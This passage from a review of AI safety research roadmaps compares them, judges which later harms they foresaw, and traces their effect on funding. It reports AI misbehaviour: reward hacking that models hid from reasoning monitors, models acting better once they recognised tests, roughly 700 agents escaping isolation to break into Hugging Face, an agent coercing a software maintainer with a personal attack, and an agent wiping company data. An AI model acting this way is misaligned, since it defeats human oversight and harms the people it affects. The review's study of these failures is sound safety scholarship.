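Another approach is to penalise the robot for being in a position to cause changes, whether or not it causes any. Information theory measures this as empowerment, which is roughly how much an observer could learn about what happens next from the robot's choices. Amodei and colleagues point out that a button that cuts the power to a million homes scores only one bit, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone. The robot might also smash the vase at once to avoid being penalised for having the option to break it later. They presented these ideas as first attempts and described where each one fails.

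Amodei and colleagues argued that bad objectives keep arising from the same few causes, and not simply from careless individual designers. One cause is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. For example, a designer might notice that cleaner offices use more bleach and reward a cleaning robot for using it, and the robot might then pour bleach down the drain. If the causes are general, a remedy found for one task may work for others, which is the main reason to treat the problem as a subject for research and not just a matter of careful design.

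"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested trip wires as one way to guard against reward hacking. Developers would deliberately leave a loophole open, monitor it, and stop the program if it exploited the loophole. The paper warned that a sufficiently capable program might recognize the trap, avoid it, and do damage somewhere less obvious.

Amodei and colleagues named privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as important related topics but left them to others. Their list of problems therefore doesn't cover the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. They also didn't rank the five problems by importance.

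### Extinction and "prepotence"

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) returned to the extreme outcomes that Amodei and colleagues had set aside. They knew of no technical agenda that discussed human extinction at length. They thought one reason was that most of the relevant work also helps with smaller problems, which researchers find easier to explain.

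They argued that if humanity dies out this century, the cause will probably be human. Humanity has survived natural hazards for the last 100 centuries. The estimated chance of a first disaster in the next century is (0 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2), or about 1%, by Laplace's rule of succession. This is a crude upper estimate for natural causes and doesn't measure the risk from AI.

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" centers on the concept of prepotence. An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would transform the human habitat at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop it. Such a system doesn't have to be as intelligent as a person or good at everything. A self-expanding network of automated mines and factories might qualify even if it couldn't hold a conversation. A prepotent system could endanger people without being hostile, because human bodies tolerate only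 a narrow range of temperatures, air and food, and most large changes to the planet would take it outside that range.

Prepotence is a useful concept because it doesn't depend on any particular design, so it would still apply if people built AI differently. Its weakness is that nobody can test in advance whether a system is "unstoppable". In one scenario that Critch and Krueger describe, a developer releases a prepotent system without recognising it as one. The concept helps researchers sort out their concerns, but a regulator couldn't use it as a test.

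Critch and Krueger sorted 29 research directions by the number of people and AI systems involved. Twelve concern one person and one system, eight concern one person with several systems, five concern several people sharing one system, and four concern several of both. They divided each group into work on understanding, instructing and controlling AI systems. They listed no directions for one person controlling several AI systems, which is now an ordinary way to work.

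One of the directions is how to shut a system down and hand over its work. Simply stopping is dangerous for a system that is flying an aircraft, much as cutting the power is dangerous for a walking robot, so somebody has to take over. Suppose an AI system has run a power grid for ten years and the engineers who used to run it have retired. Even if the off switch works perfectly, nobody will dare to press it. Research on handover therefore has to cover what people need to know and practise beforehand, as well as how the software stops.

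Critch and Krueger discussed how each research direction might do harm, which few roadmaps do. They were especially worried about safety methods that work on present systems but fail on stronger ones, because these could leave developers falsely confident. They deliberately left out most harms short of extinction and did not argue for any order of priority. They wrote for researchers who already cared about the subject and wanted somewhere to start.

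### The Singapore Consensus of 2025

Five years later, the leading AI systems were general-purpose models, which can write, program, interpret images and sometimes control robots. The roadmaps also had many more authors. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) began as a draft by a committee of eight, including Russell and Tegmark. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft in Singapore on 26 April 2025. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and several governments' AI safety institutes.

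Because so many participants were rivals, the organisers looked for research that companies could share without losing a competitive advantage. They compared this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange safety information. An AI company might, for instance, warn others that a new kind of model helps criminals, so that they could all guard against it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that some of this knowledge is awkward to share, because a method for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities helps attackers as well as testers.

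The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities groups the research into three areas. Assessment means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. Development means building a system that behaves as intended, and here the paper keeps the 2015 distinction between building the system right and building the right system. Control means watching a system after release and stepping in when something goes wrong. The final part of control is helping society to adapt.

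One of the assessment questions was how to measure AI risks. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, may measure test-taking skill instead of the ability they are named after, and small changes in procedure can give two testers different results. A regulator who can't trust the measurements has to demand a large safety margin. Better measurement would allow smaller margins, so developers also have a commercial reason to want this research. The science of measurement had its own heading in the 2025 version but doesn't in the 2026 version.

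Song and colleagues left out policy research and concentrated on general-purpose systems. They warned that technical solutions would be necessary but not sufficient.

### What changed in 2026

The organisers held a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, and published the revision in July. Few of the plans in other fields were fully revised that quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added societal resilience as a fourth area, because a year of growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

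They also gave more weight to misuse, particularly cyberattacks, biological weapons and sexual images made without consent. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, got more attention because they had come within 3 to 12 months of the best closed ones. AI agents also got more attention, and have their own companion report. A note for policymakers sorts the research into seven practical fields, including child safety and mental health, so that officials can find the relevant questions without reading the whole document.

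The control area still has broadly the same purpose, but it now has to account for systems that may resist or evade supervision, and for companies that use AI to supervise other AI.

Bengio and colleagues excluded narrow systems such as self-driving cars. They cover a robot only if it runs on a general-purpose model, and even then they offer little to its makers. They do suggest using simulations to find out early whether general-purpose vision models would let many more people misuse autonomous drones.

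### Tests that a model can recognise

Safety testers assume that a system behaves in a test as it will in use. Some recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which Bengio and colleagues call evaluation awareness. The testing company Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of alignment, because the model's output so often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test.

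The size of the error depends on how often the model notices that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises (these figures are invented). It will misbehave in only 0.4% of tests, so the testers will underestimate its rate of misbehaviour fivefold. If it recognises every test, they will find no misbehaviour. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because the model can recognise those too. Apollo could at least read the model's remarks, but a model might recognise a test without remarking on it.

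Bengio and colleagues suggest removing the clues that let a model recognise a test, designing tests that are harder to game, and watching for suspicious behaviour during testing. Removing the clues is probably the most useful of these for now, but models may get better at spotting tests as developers get better at disguising them, which was also a weakness of the 2016 trip wires.

Testers can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests missed that a version of GPT-4o flattered its users so much that it endorsed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. In a large competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways round the safeguards of 19 AI systems already on the market. The worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on what a system might do, and nobody has an established method for finding the upper bound.

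### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and ban the people who make them. Neither safeguard works once people can download the model, because they can remove its refusals with some further training. Researchers have therefore asked whether a model could lack the dangerous knowledge in the first place.

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. Developers can try to suppress part of that knowledge afterwards, a method called machine unlearning. When outside testers retrained such models on the suppressed subject, even those treated with the best methods resisted relearning it for only a few hundred training steps. The alternative is to filter the text before pretraining. In a 2025 experiment, Kyle O'Brien,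 Stephen Casper and others filtered out text about biological hazards, and the resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as models treated after pretraining. Casper also helped coordinate the writing of the 2025 Consensus and was a lead writer of the 2026 one, so he was partly recommending his own line of work, though the difference he and his co-authors found is large.

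The filter is the difficult part. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a collection has a billion documents, of which 10,000 are dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones while wrongly removing 1% of the rest. It removes 9,900 dangerous documents and about 10 million harmless ones, and leaves 100 dangerous ones behind. Most of the harmless documents it removes will probably be about biology and medicine, so the model may become a worse assistant to doctors even though only 1% of the text is lost. A stricter filter would leave fewer dangerous documents but remove more of these harmless ones.

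Bengio and colleagues want training-data filters that miss less harmful material, remove less harmless material, cost less to run and work in many languages. They also want to know which abilities filtering can prevent, since biology depends on particular facts but a skill like deception may not. Testing this is slow and expensive because each experiment requires training a model from the beginning. Filtering also can't stop somebody from giving the finished model a textbook to read, but it is currently the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model. Companies could also share filters for child abuse images and weapons instructions without giving up much, since none of them gains anything from having that material.

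### Preparing for harm that gets through

Resilience research assumes that some prevention will fail. New AI models have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. These discoveries help if the software's owners repair the flaws before criminals use them.

The time available depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a closed model can find a certain kind of flaw today, a downloadable one can do so in six months, and hospitals need nine months to install the repairs. The hospitals are then exposed for three months. Michele Mosca made the same comparison for quantum computers, in years rather than months. Research that cut the installation time to five months would close the gap without making any AI model safer. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask for AI tools that favour defenders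 and for faster ways to distribute repairs. For biological threats, they want companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers' orders.

They also want earlier warnings, and cite a study of posts on a ChatGPT discussion forum, where talk of emotional dependence on the chatbot rose sharply almost six months before the mainstream press reported it. But the researchers already knew what to look for. Someone watching the forum at the time would have seen many other topics rise and fall and had to guess which one mattered. A shared system for reporting incidents, like the accident data that aircraft makers pool, would involve less guesswork because people would be reporting actual harm.

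Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that resilience improves with practice but that severe disasters give few chances to practise. They therefore want societies to learn from the present wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks before worse ones come. This resembles Wildavsky's case for learning from small failures, but Bengio and colleagues want the research done at the same time.

For some harms, more research isn't the main need. Bengio and colleagues say that the science of preventing sexual images of children is fairly mature, and that the obstacles are a lack of common standards, companies' reluctance to use them, and safeguards that users can easily remove.

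### Ten principles for AI agents

An agent with access to someone's email and files can do damage before anyone notices. In July 2025, one wiped a software company's data. A model is also often more likely to carry out harmful requests when it runs as an agent than when it runs in a chat window. The companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, based partly on what leading developers already do.

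| Stage | Principle | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | Give the agent only the access its task requires |
| | Traceable identity | Make it possible to tell which agent acted, and for whom |
| | Auditability | Keep records that let people reconstruct what happened |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | Show that the agent works before relying on it |
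| | Adversarial resilience | Protect it from people who try to hijack it |
| | Multi-agent stability | Stop one agent's errors from spreading to others |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | Check its behaviour while it works |
| | Interruptibility | Make sure that people can stop it |
| | Legibility | Make its actions understandable |
| | Human oversight | Keep people in a position to intervene |

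Several of these principles would also suit robots. Least privilege is the same idea as the RAND proposal to give a robot no more ability than its job needs, and an emergency stop is a form of interruptibility. The principles differ in maturity. Developers increasingly give agents identity credentials, for example, but they don't yet train agents to deal safely with rival or hostile ones, and methods from older research on groups of programs have not carried over to the leading models. Bengio and colleagues also rightly find that responsibility is spread among model developers, businesses that use agents, cloud companies and open-source programmers. This spread makes it easy for each of them to leave the hard parts to somebody else.

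### A developer's plan and an institute's plan

Song and colleagues drew on existing plans from developers and government institutes. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) is a list for outside researchers, who often ask what work they can do now that developers will find useful later. It covers testing models' abilities and alignment, understanding their internal workings, supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and resisting attacks. Nearly all of it concerns the model itself, and it offers little guidance on work such as repairing hospital software or screening DNA orders.

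The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 research agenda starts mostly from the dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, crime, autonomous systems, AI's influence on people, and the resilience of society. It also includes work on safeguards, control and alignment. It is much closer in coverage to the 2026 Consensus than Anthropic's list is.

The institute's agenda has a practical advantage over both, because it describes work for the institute's own teams, so it is clear who is responsible if the work doesn't happen. Anthropic can apply a finding directly to its next model, which the institute can't do. The contributors to the Consensus include people from both kinds of organisation, but as a group they have no staff, budget or model.

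### Rankings, deadlines and owners

| Roadmap | Aim | Assumed technology | Ranking | Deadlines | Named owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | Make AI robust and beneficial | Agents built from parts that engineers can check | None, only short-term and long-term groups | None | None |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Prevent accidents | Reinforcement learning and other machine learning | None | None | None |
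| Critch and Krueger, 2020 | Prevent human extinction | Any AI that people could not stop | None | None | None |
| Song and colleagues, 2025 | Find priorities that rivals share | General-purpose models and agents | None | None | None |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Update those priorities and manage agents | More capable agents and open-weight models | Some questions marked as urgent, but no order | None | None |

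None of the five roadmaps sets deadlines, names who is responsible for the work or gives a full ranking like the one in Gekker and colleagues' *AI Security Priorities*. This hardly matters for the early ones, since a handful of academics had no authority to set dates for others. The gap is more serious in 2026, when Bengio and colleagues warn that a major biological attack using AI may be possible "within months or years" and that better tests of dangerous abilities may be critical within several months. They also concede that the contributors disagree about what order the research should follow. A government that took the warning seriously would still have to decide which tests to pay for first, who should build them and by when.

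## How well the roadmaps foresaw later failures

Almost any old list of dangers looks prophetic to a generous reader, so this section sets out its scoring rule before the cases. A harm counts as foreseen only if a roadmap described how it would come about, specifically enough for a reader at the time to say what would count as an instance. "A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own vision" meets this standard, but "Robots may behave unpredictably" does not, because any surprise would satisfy it. A harm counts as partly foreseen if a roadmap named only the harm or only the mechanism, and otherwise as missed.

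The table applies the rule to Veruggio's 2006 robotics roadmap, the research priorities that Russell and colleagues published in 2015, and the five problems that Amodei and colleagues set out in 2016. The marks for the 2006 roadmap are based on its lists of problems for the eight fields of robotics, where the contributors made their predictions.

| Harm by 2026 | 2006 | 2015 | 2016 | Passage behind the best mark |
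|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models cheat on the measure used to train them | Missed | Foreseen | Foreseen | 2016: a robot rewarded for not seeing messes "might simply close its eyes" |
| Models behave better when they recognise a test | Missed | Missed | Foreseen | 2016: a capable agent could "see through" a trip wire and avoid it |
| Agents exceed their authority | Missed | Foreseen | Partly | 2015: information and "improved freedom of action" help with many tasks, so systems may seek them |
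| Hundreds of separate agents organise themselves | Partly | Missed | Missed | 2006: "self organising robot teams", with unpredictable behaviour |
| An agent pressures a person who blocks its work | Missed | Partly | Foreseen | 2016: an agent whose reward depends on a person has an "incentive to coerce or harm them" |
| Driverless cars enter closed roads | Missed | Partly | Foreseen | 2016: a check that the "route is clear" may fail silently in unfamiliar conditions |
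| People rely emotionally on chatbots | Foreseen | Missed | Missed | 2006: children may treat a robot as a friend; lonely users need monitoring |
| AI persuades people very effectively | Partly | Missed | Partly | 2006: humanoids as a "tool used to control human beings" |
| Young people lose work | Partly | Partly | Missed | 2015: asks which jobs machines will take, and in what order |
| People make sexual images of others without consent | Missed | Missed | Missed | None |

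Between them, the groups foresaw six of the ten harms and partly foresaw three more. Amodei and colleagues foresaw four, Russell and colleagues two, and Veruggio's contributors one. The harms the computer scientists foresaw all involve machines doing something their designers didn't want. They foresaw none of the four harms at the bottom of the table, which come from people using machines that work.

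### Cheating models and escaping agents

Reward hacking is the clearest successful prediction. Amodei and colleagues explained that a system in training has no reason to treat a flaw in its reward as an error, since to the system the flaw is "simply how the environment works". They expected reward hacking to become more common as agents became more complex, and warned that it could go unnoticed inside a larger system.

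While preparing its Gemini 4 Argon model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. This happened in a small training run, separate from any product. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while the model's use of words about hacking fell by 61%, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (Cheng, 2026). The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

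Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260. Hacks that the model didn't mention would then have risen from 112 to about 459, and hacks that it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801. A supervisor who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a fall of about 10%, even though the total rose by 26%. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

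The 2016 warning about trip wires has also held up. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post, describes a quick and explicitly tentative test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In one environment that offered an obvious chance to cheat, the model cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the instructions mentioned that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same change reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Across all the traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for the next best model, and peralice briefly thought that Anthropic might have solved the problem. But Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system.

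The largest incident of 2026 began in an OpenAI cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Russell and colleagues had written in 2015 that a system with almost any goal might seek information and freedom of action, and that researchers should study containers for such systems and defences against attacks from inside. A reader in 2015 could have recognised a program that left its container to learn about its own test as an example of this behaviour.

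None of the three roadmaps described a swarm of agents that formed without anyone planning it. Veruggio's contributors discussed self-organising teams of robots, but they meant teams that somebody assembled on purpose. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the agents in the hack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and often acted purely to help one another. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, found this communication and selflessness the most frightening part. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, concluded that people have no good way to oversee such swarms. No research question in the roadmaps would have led directly to a method for doing so.

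A smaller case fits well with the 2016 warning by Amodei and colleagues that an agent might coerce a person whose judgement determined its reward. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent whose code was rejected by a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The maintainer wasn't rewarding the agent in the technical sense, but its task depended on his approval.

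The roadmaps' record on driverless cars is less certain. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Amodei and colleagues described this failure exactly if the cars misread an unfamiliar scene, but only partly if the fault lay in a map or a driving rule. Veruggio's contributors listed autonomous road vehicles but named no road hazards.

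### Companions, persuasion, jobs and images

The robotics contributors did best on "problems of attachment" to humanoids, a subject that the computer scientists ignored. They worried that robot toys could make children lose touch with the real world. They also listed as a benefit that an only child might treat a robot as a friend or brother.

The artificial friend turned out to be a chatbot. 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. The survey can't establish whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so there has been no general loss of touch with the real world.

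On persuasion, Veruggio's contributors predicted control, and Amodei and colleagues wanted agents that would pursue a reward without trying to manipulate people, but neither group explained how the control or manipulation would work. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

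Secret influence, which is closer to what "control" suggests, has had weaker results. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot covertly argued against people's views on an economic policy. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

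In 2015, Russell and colleagues asked how automation would affect "different kinds of information workers". They expected the burden to fall along lines of race, class and gender, and didn't mention age. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who gave them feedback, later co-wrote *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. It is uncertain how much of that gap AI caused. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

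None of the three groups foresaw AI-generated sexual images. Veruggio's contributors expected sexual robots, which they hoped might reduce the exploitation of women and children. Amodei and colleagues cited generative adversarial networks, an early technique for producing realistic pictures, but only as a model for a way to catch reward hacking. By December 2026 AI-generated sexual images were a serious enough problem for the European Union to ban apps that make them, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

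### Predictions that have not come true

In 2006, Veruggio's contributors made predictions for the next ten years, and twenty have now passed. They forecast humanoids that people might sometimes mistake for humans, robots that would work as sexual partners in fields from therapy to prostitution, and mechanically enhanced soldiers who would suffer from overstress and dehumanisation. None of these is a common problem in 2026. Machines have impersonated people, but in text. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes agents that posed as the administrator of a German-language wiki.

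Russell and colleagues asked whether autonomous weapons might start wars by accident, and no known war has begun that way. They also worried that a program which rewrites itself could not prove its successor safe. This hasn't become a practical obstacle, mainly because nobody can prove today's leading systems safe. They imagined a flood of lawsuits if driverless cars halved road deaths, but that scenario remains untested. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, but the company has far too few cars to halve a nation's road deaths.

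Of the problems listed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), dangerous exploration has caused the least visible trouble. The paper's example was a cleaning robot that learns by trial and error and might put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Developers do much of this training in simulation instead, which is one of the precautions the paper recommended. The lack of visible accidents may be because the precaution worked, or because few robots learn to mop in people's homes yet.

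Neither AI roadmap gave dates, so a defender can always say that a predicted problem that hasn't appeared is still to come. Veruggio's contributors look worse because they set a time horizon, which made their predictions easier to prove wrong.

### Judging with the answers in hand

Two people who followed the Hugging Face attack closely disagree about how predictable it was. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, called it "exactly what has been predicted" and said this was true on more levels at once than he had thought possible. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had been "very wrong about", although she was one of METR's investigators and already knew that an attack had occurred. She had assumed that either a few agents had escaped separately, one agent had spawned several others, or OpenAI had set up a test for groups of agents.

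They can both be right, because Mowshowitz was judging the type of event and Cotra was judging its form. A roadmap can predict the right type of event and still leave its readers unprepared, because a defence against one escaped agent may not work against 700 that help each other.

Moody objects to calling agents "rogue" because he considers the word an anthropomorphism that obscures the real issues. His objection does not apply to the better passages in the roadmaps. A program that earns points for a high score will tend towards whatever raises the score, and this does not require it to be rebelling. Readers who remember only "machines escape human control" may think the roadmaps contain a vaguer and more dramatic prediction than they do.

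The scores also depend heavily on the scoring rule. Amodei and colleagues gave one line each to "abuse", meaning the use of machine learning to attack or harm people, and to the economic and social consequences of machine learning. Counting those lines as predictions would add sexual images, persuasion and jobs, raising their total from four to seven. A stricter judge might decide that three harms were not foreseen: the driverless cars, because the cause is uncertain; the attack on the maintainer, because he gave no reward in training; and the companions, because the contributors had robots in mind. The number of harms that anyone foresaw would then drop from six to three.

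Choosing different cases has a similar effect. In 2006 Veruggio's contributors warned that people might convert civilian robots into weapons, as soldiers in Ukraine have done with ordinary drones. In 2015 Russell and colleagues discussed AI that finds flaws in other programs, and Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, date Anthropic's discovery of state-level hacking ability in one of its models to March 2026. Adding both cases would make the score eight hits out of twelve. The score would be six out of twelve if the two added cases were instead the use of copyrighted books as training data and the electricity demand of data centres, which none of the three groups listed.

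Russell and colleagues also used selected cases. To show that confident denials are unreliable, they recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction, and that the Astronomer Royal called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. People retell these stories because the denials were wrong, and they rarely quote scientists who correctly said that something wouldn't work.

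The success of the 2016 paper also creates a less obvious bias. Researchers learned its vocabulary, so they look for reward hacking and record it under that name. Google's report has a section on "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". A harm that no roadmap named may be just as common but much harder to find in the records.

Forecasters who judge their own predictions may also be biased. Yudkowsky and colleagues, for example, assessed how their own book had aged after a year. A fairer test would be to give each passage to someone who hasn't seen the list of incidents, ask for three examples of what it predicts, and then compare those examples with events. This would take little effort, and the test could include invented incidents to show how often a passage fits something that never happened.

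### The wrong kind of machine

LeCun's argument about airliners and turbojets concerned machines that nobody had built yet. A critic could use it to charge that the roadmap authors planned for the wrong machine and drew other researchers' attention to it. The robotics contributors expected machines with bodies, Russell and colleagues hoped for agents built from separate modules, and Amodei and colleagues mostly assumed programs that learn by collecting rewards, as in a video game. The systems that reached a billion people instead began by learning to predict text.

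"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said in 2016 that systems which "simply output a recommendation", such as speech systems, typically have limited potential to cause harm. That was reasonable at the time, but a system can cause harm through persuasion and emotional reliance just by talking to people. Anyone who used the sentence to set priorities would have put chatbots near the bottom. The paper also left privacy, abuse and economics to others, so some of its omissions were choices about scope rather than failures of foresight. But a funder who relied on its list alone would still have had no plan for those problems.

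Some of the problems, however, did not depend on the type of machine. Amodei and colleagues expected similar issues in other kinds of AI. A game-playing agent that exploits a glitch for points and a language model that exploits a flawed test have the same fault, because the measure is easier to satisfy than the intention behind it.

Chatbot flattery shows even better that a roadmap can foresee the cause of a failure without foreseeing where it will occur. Amodei and colleagues noted that designers who can't carefully inspect every job may train a cleaning robot on an easier measure, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office. The robot may then learn to hide a mess under the rug. In 2025 a version of GPT-4o flattered its users harmfully, and OpenAI partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also an easy substitute for careful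 judgement.

Developers have also moved back towards the kind of machine envisaged in 2016. They now train language models with rewards after the first stage of learning from text, and use them as agents that act over many steps. In 2020, when the best-known language models only continued a piece of text, the 2016 list would probably have seemed much less relevant than it does today, and its apparent relevance may change again by 2032. The objection therefore applies more to plans tied to a particular design, such as the hope for modules that engineers could verify one by one, than to plans that start from a general difficulty, such as measuring what people actually want.

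### Ten years of reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues suggested ten approaches to reward hacking, including capping the reward, combining several rewards, and having a second system search for ways to fool the first. They also wrote that a full solution seemed very difficult. Ten years later the problem remains unsolved, and the better models sometimes cheat in ways that are harder to see.

Amodei and colleagues' ten suggestions included keeping an agent from understanding how its reward is generated, since it can't easily manipulate what it doesn't understand. The Hugging Face attack suggests that secrecy can also give an agent a reason to look for the hidden information. OpenAI's agents weren't sure how their test was scored, and apparently attacked Hugging Face largely to find out. But withholding information is much cruder than the paper's proposal, which would have made the agent unable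 to represent the information at all.

The basic science is also young. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make unwanted traits more common, and notes that qualitative arguments still dominate the subject. Researchers could have begun such measurements years earlier on simpler systems, though nobody knows whether the results would have applied to more complex ones.

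For someone deciding whether to fund early research, the table answers a slightly wrong question. It shows how many later harms somebody had foreseen, but a funder needs to know how many of the problems on a list turn up. Four of the five problems from 2016 arguably have:

- reward hacking, in Google's training run and elsewhere
- side effects, as when an agent wiped a company's data in 2025
- weak oversight, in the flattering chatbot
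- unfamiliar conditions, if those misled the driverless cars

That is far above the 30% chance of applying in the worked example about when to start research, and it counts against the most extreme form of nearsightedness. But the worked example was about a remedy that fits the failure, and identifying a relevant problem doesn't guarantee finding such a remedy. For example, a program that learned to move blocks around imaginary vases would not have protected the company's data.

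The persistence of reward hacking doesn't show that the early work was useless, either. Nobody can know what 2026 would look like if the 2016 paper had never been written. Cheating might be more common or harder to recognise, or it might be about the same, since developers would have met the problem in their own training runs and had to name it.

Cryptographers had a long warning too, and used it to develop codes that don't depend on factoring. Researchers have had warning of reward hacking since 2016, but they still have no way to show that a measure can't be gamed by a system more capable than those they have tested.

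## How roadmaps have been used

A warning like the 2016 one about reward hacking can reduce harm only if somebody pays for research or changes a decision. Uptake is what funders, developers, standards bodies and lawmakers do because of a roadmap. It is hard to establish, since many things that followed the roadmaps might have happened anyway. This section treats influence as documented if somebody involved in a decision named the roadmap as a reason, or if the resulting document refers to it. Similar wording alone is not enough, because two groups can easily have the same idea.

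### Grants

The priorities document by Russell and colleagues has the best-documented influence on funding. It came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation, organised in Puerto Rico in January 2015. FLI based its open letter on the document, and Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". FLI's call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), referred applicants to the priorities document for suitable topics and excluded work meant to make AI more capable.

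FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years. One team was to study how AI systems could explain their decisions, another how people could keep meaningful control of weapons, and three how a system could learn what people want by watching them. Most of the money came from Musk's donation, and the other $1,186,000 came from the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

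The people who wrote the plan also helped to spend the money. Max Tegmark was FLI's president, Daniel Dewey helped run the competition, and Stuart Russell led one of the winning projects. FLI did use expert reviewers, and it makes sense for people who understand a plan to carry it out. But the case is better evidence of what authors who have a donor can do than of whether a roadmap can persuade strangers.

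Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that, about halfway through the grants, the teams had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Dewey, who by then worked for Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising and unlikely to have happened without the grants, while at least some of another 14 might have gone ahead anyway. He had little confidence in these judgements, and he had helped to run the competition he was assessing. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers who describe their existing work as safety research to win a grant.

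Many of the projects received small grants of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy suspected that this advice had led some strong applicants to withdraw, which partly explained why the winning projects included rather little deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Today's leading AI systems all depend on deep learning. The priorities document covered it only thinly to begin with, and a rushed competition with small budgets probably made the gap worse.

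The 2015 documents also reached a government funder. According to Open Philanthropy, Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals. NSF published the call, *Self-Monitoring and Self-Assessing Intelligent Systems Research* (2015), that August. Open Philanthropy also wondered whether the publicity had encouraged a military research programme on AI that can explain itself, but had no specific evidence for this.

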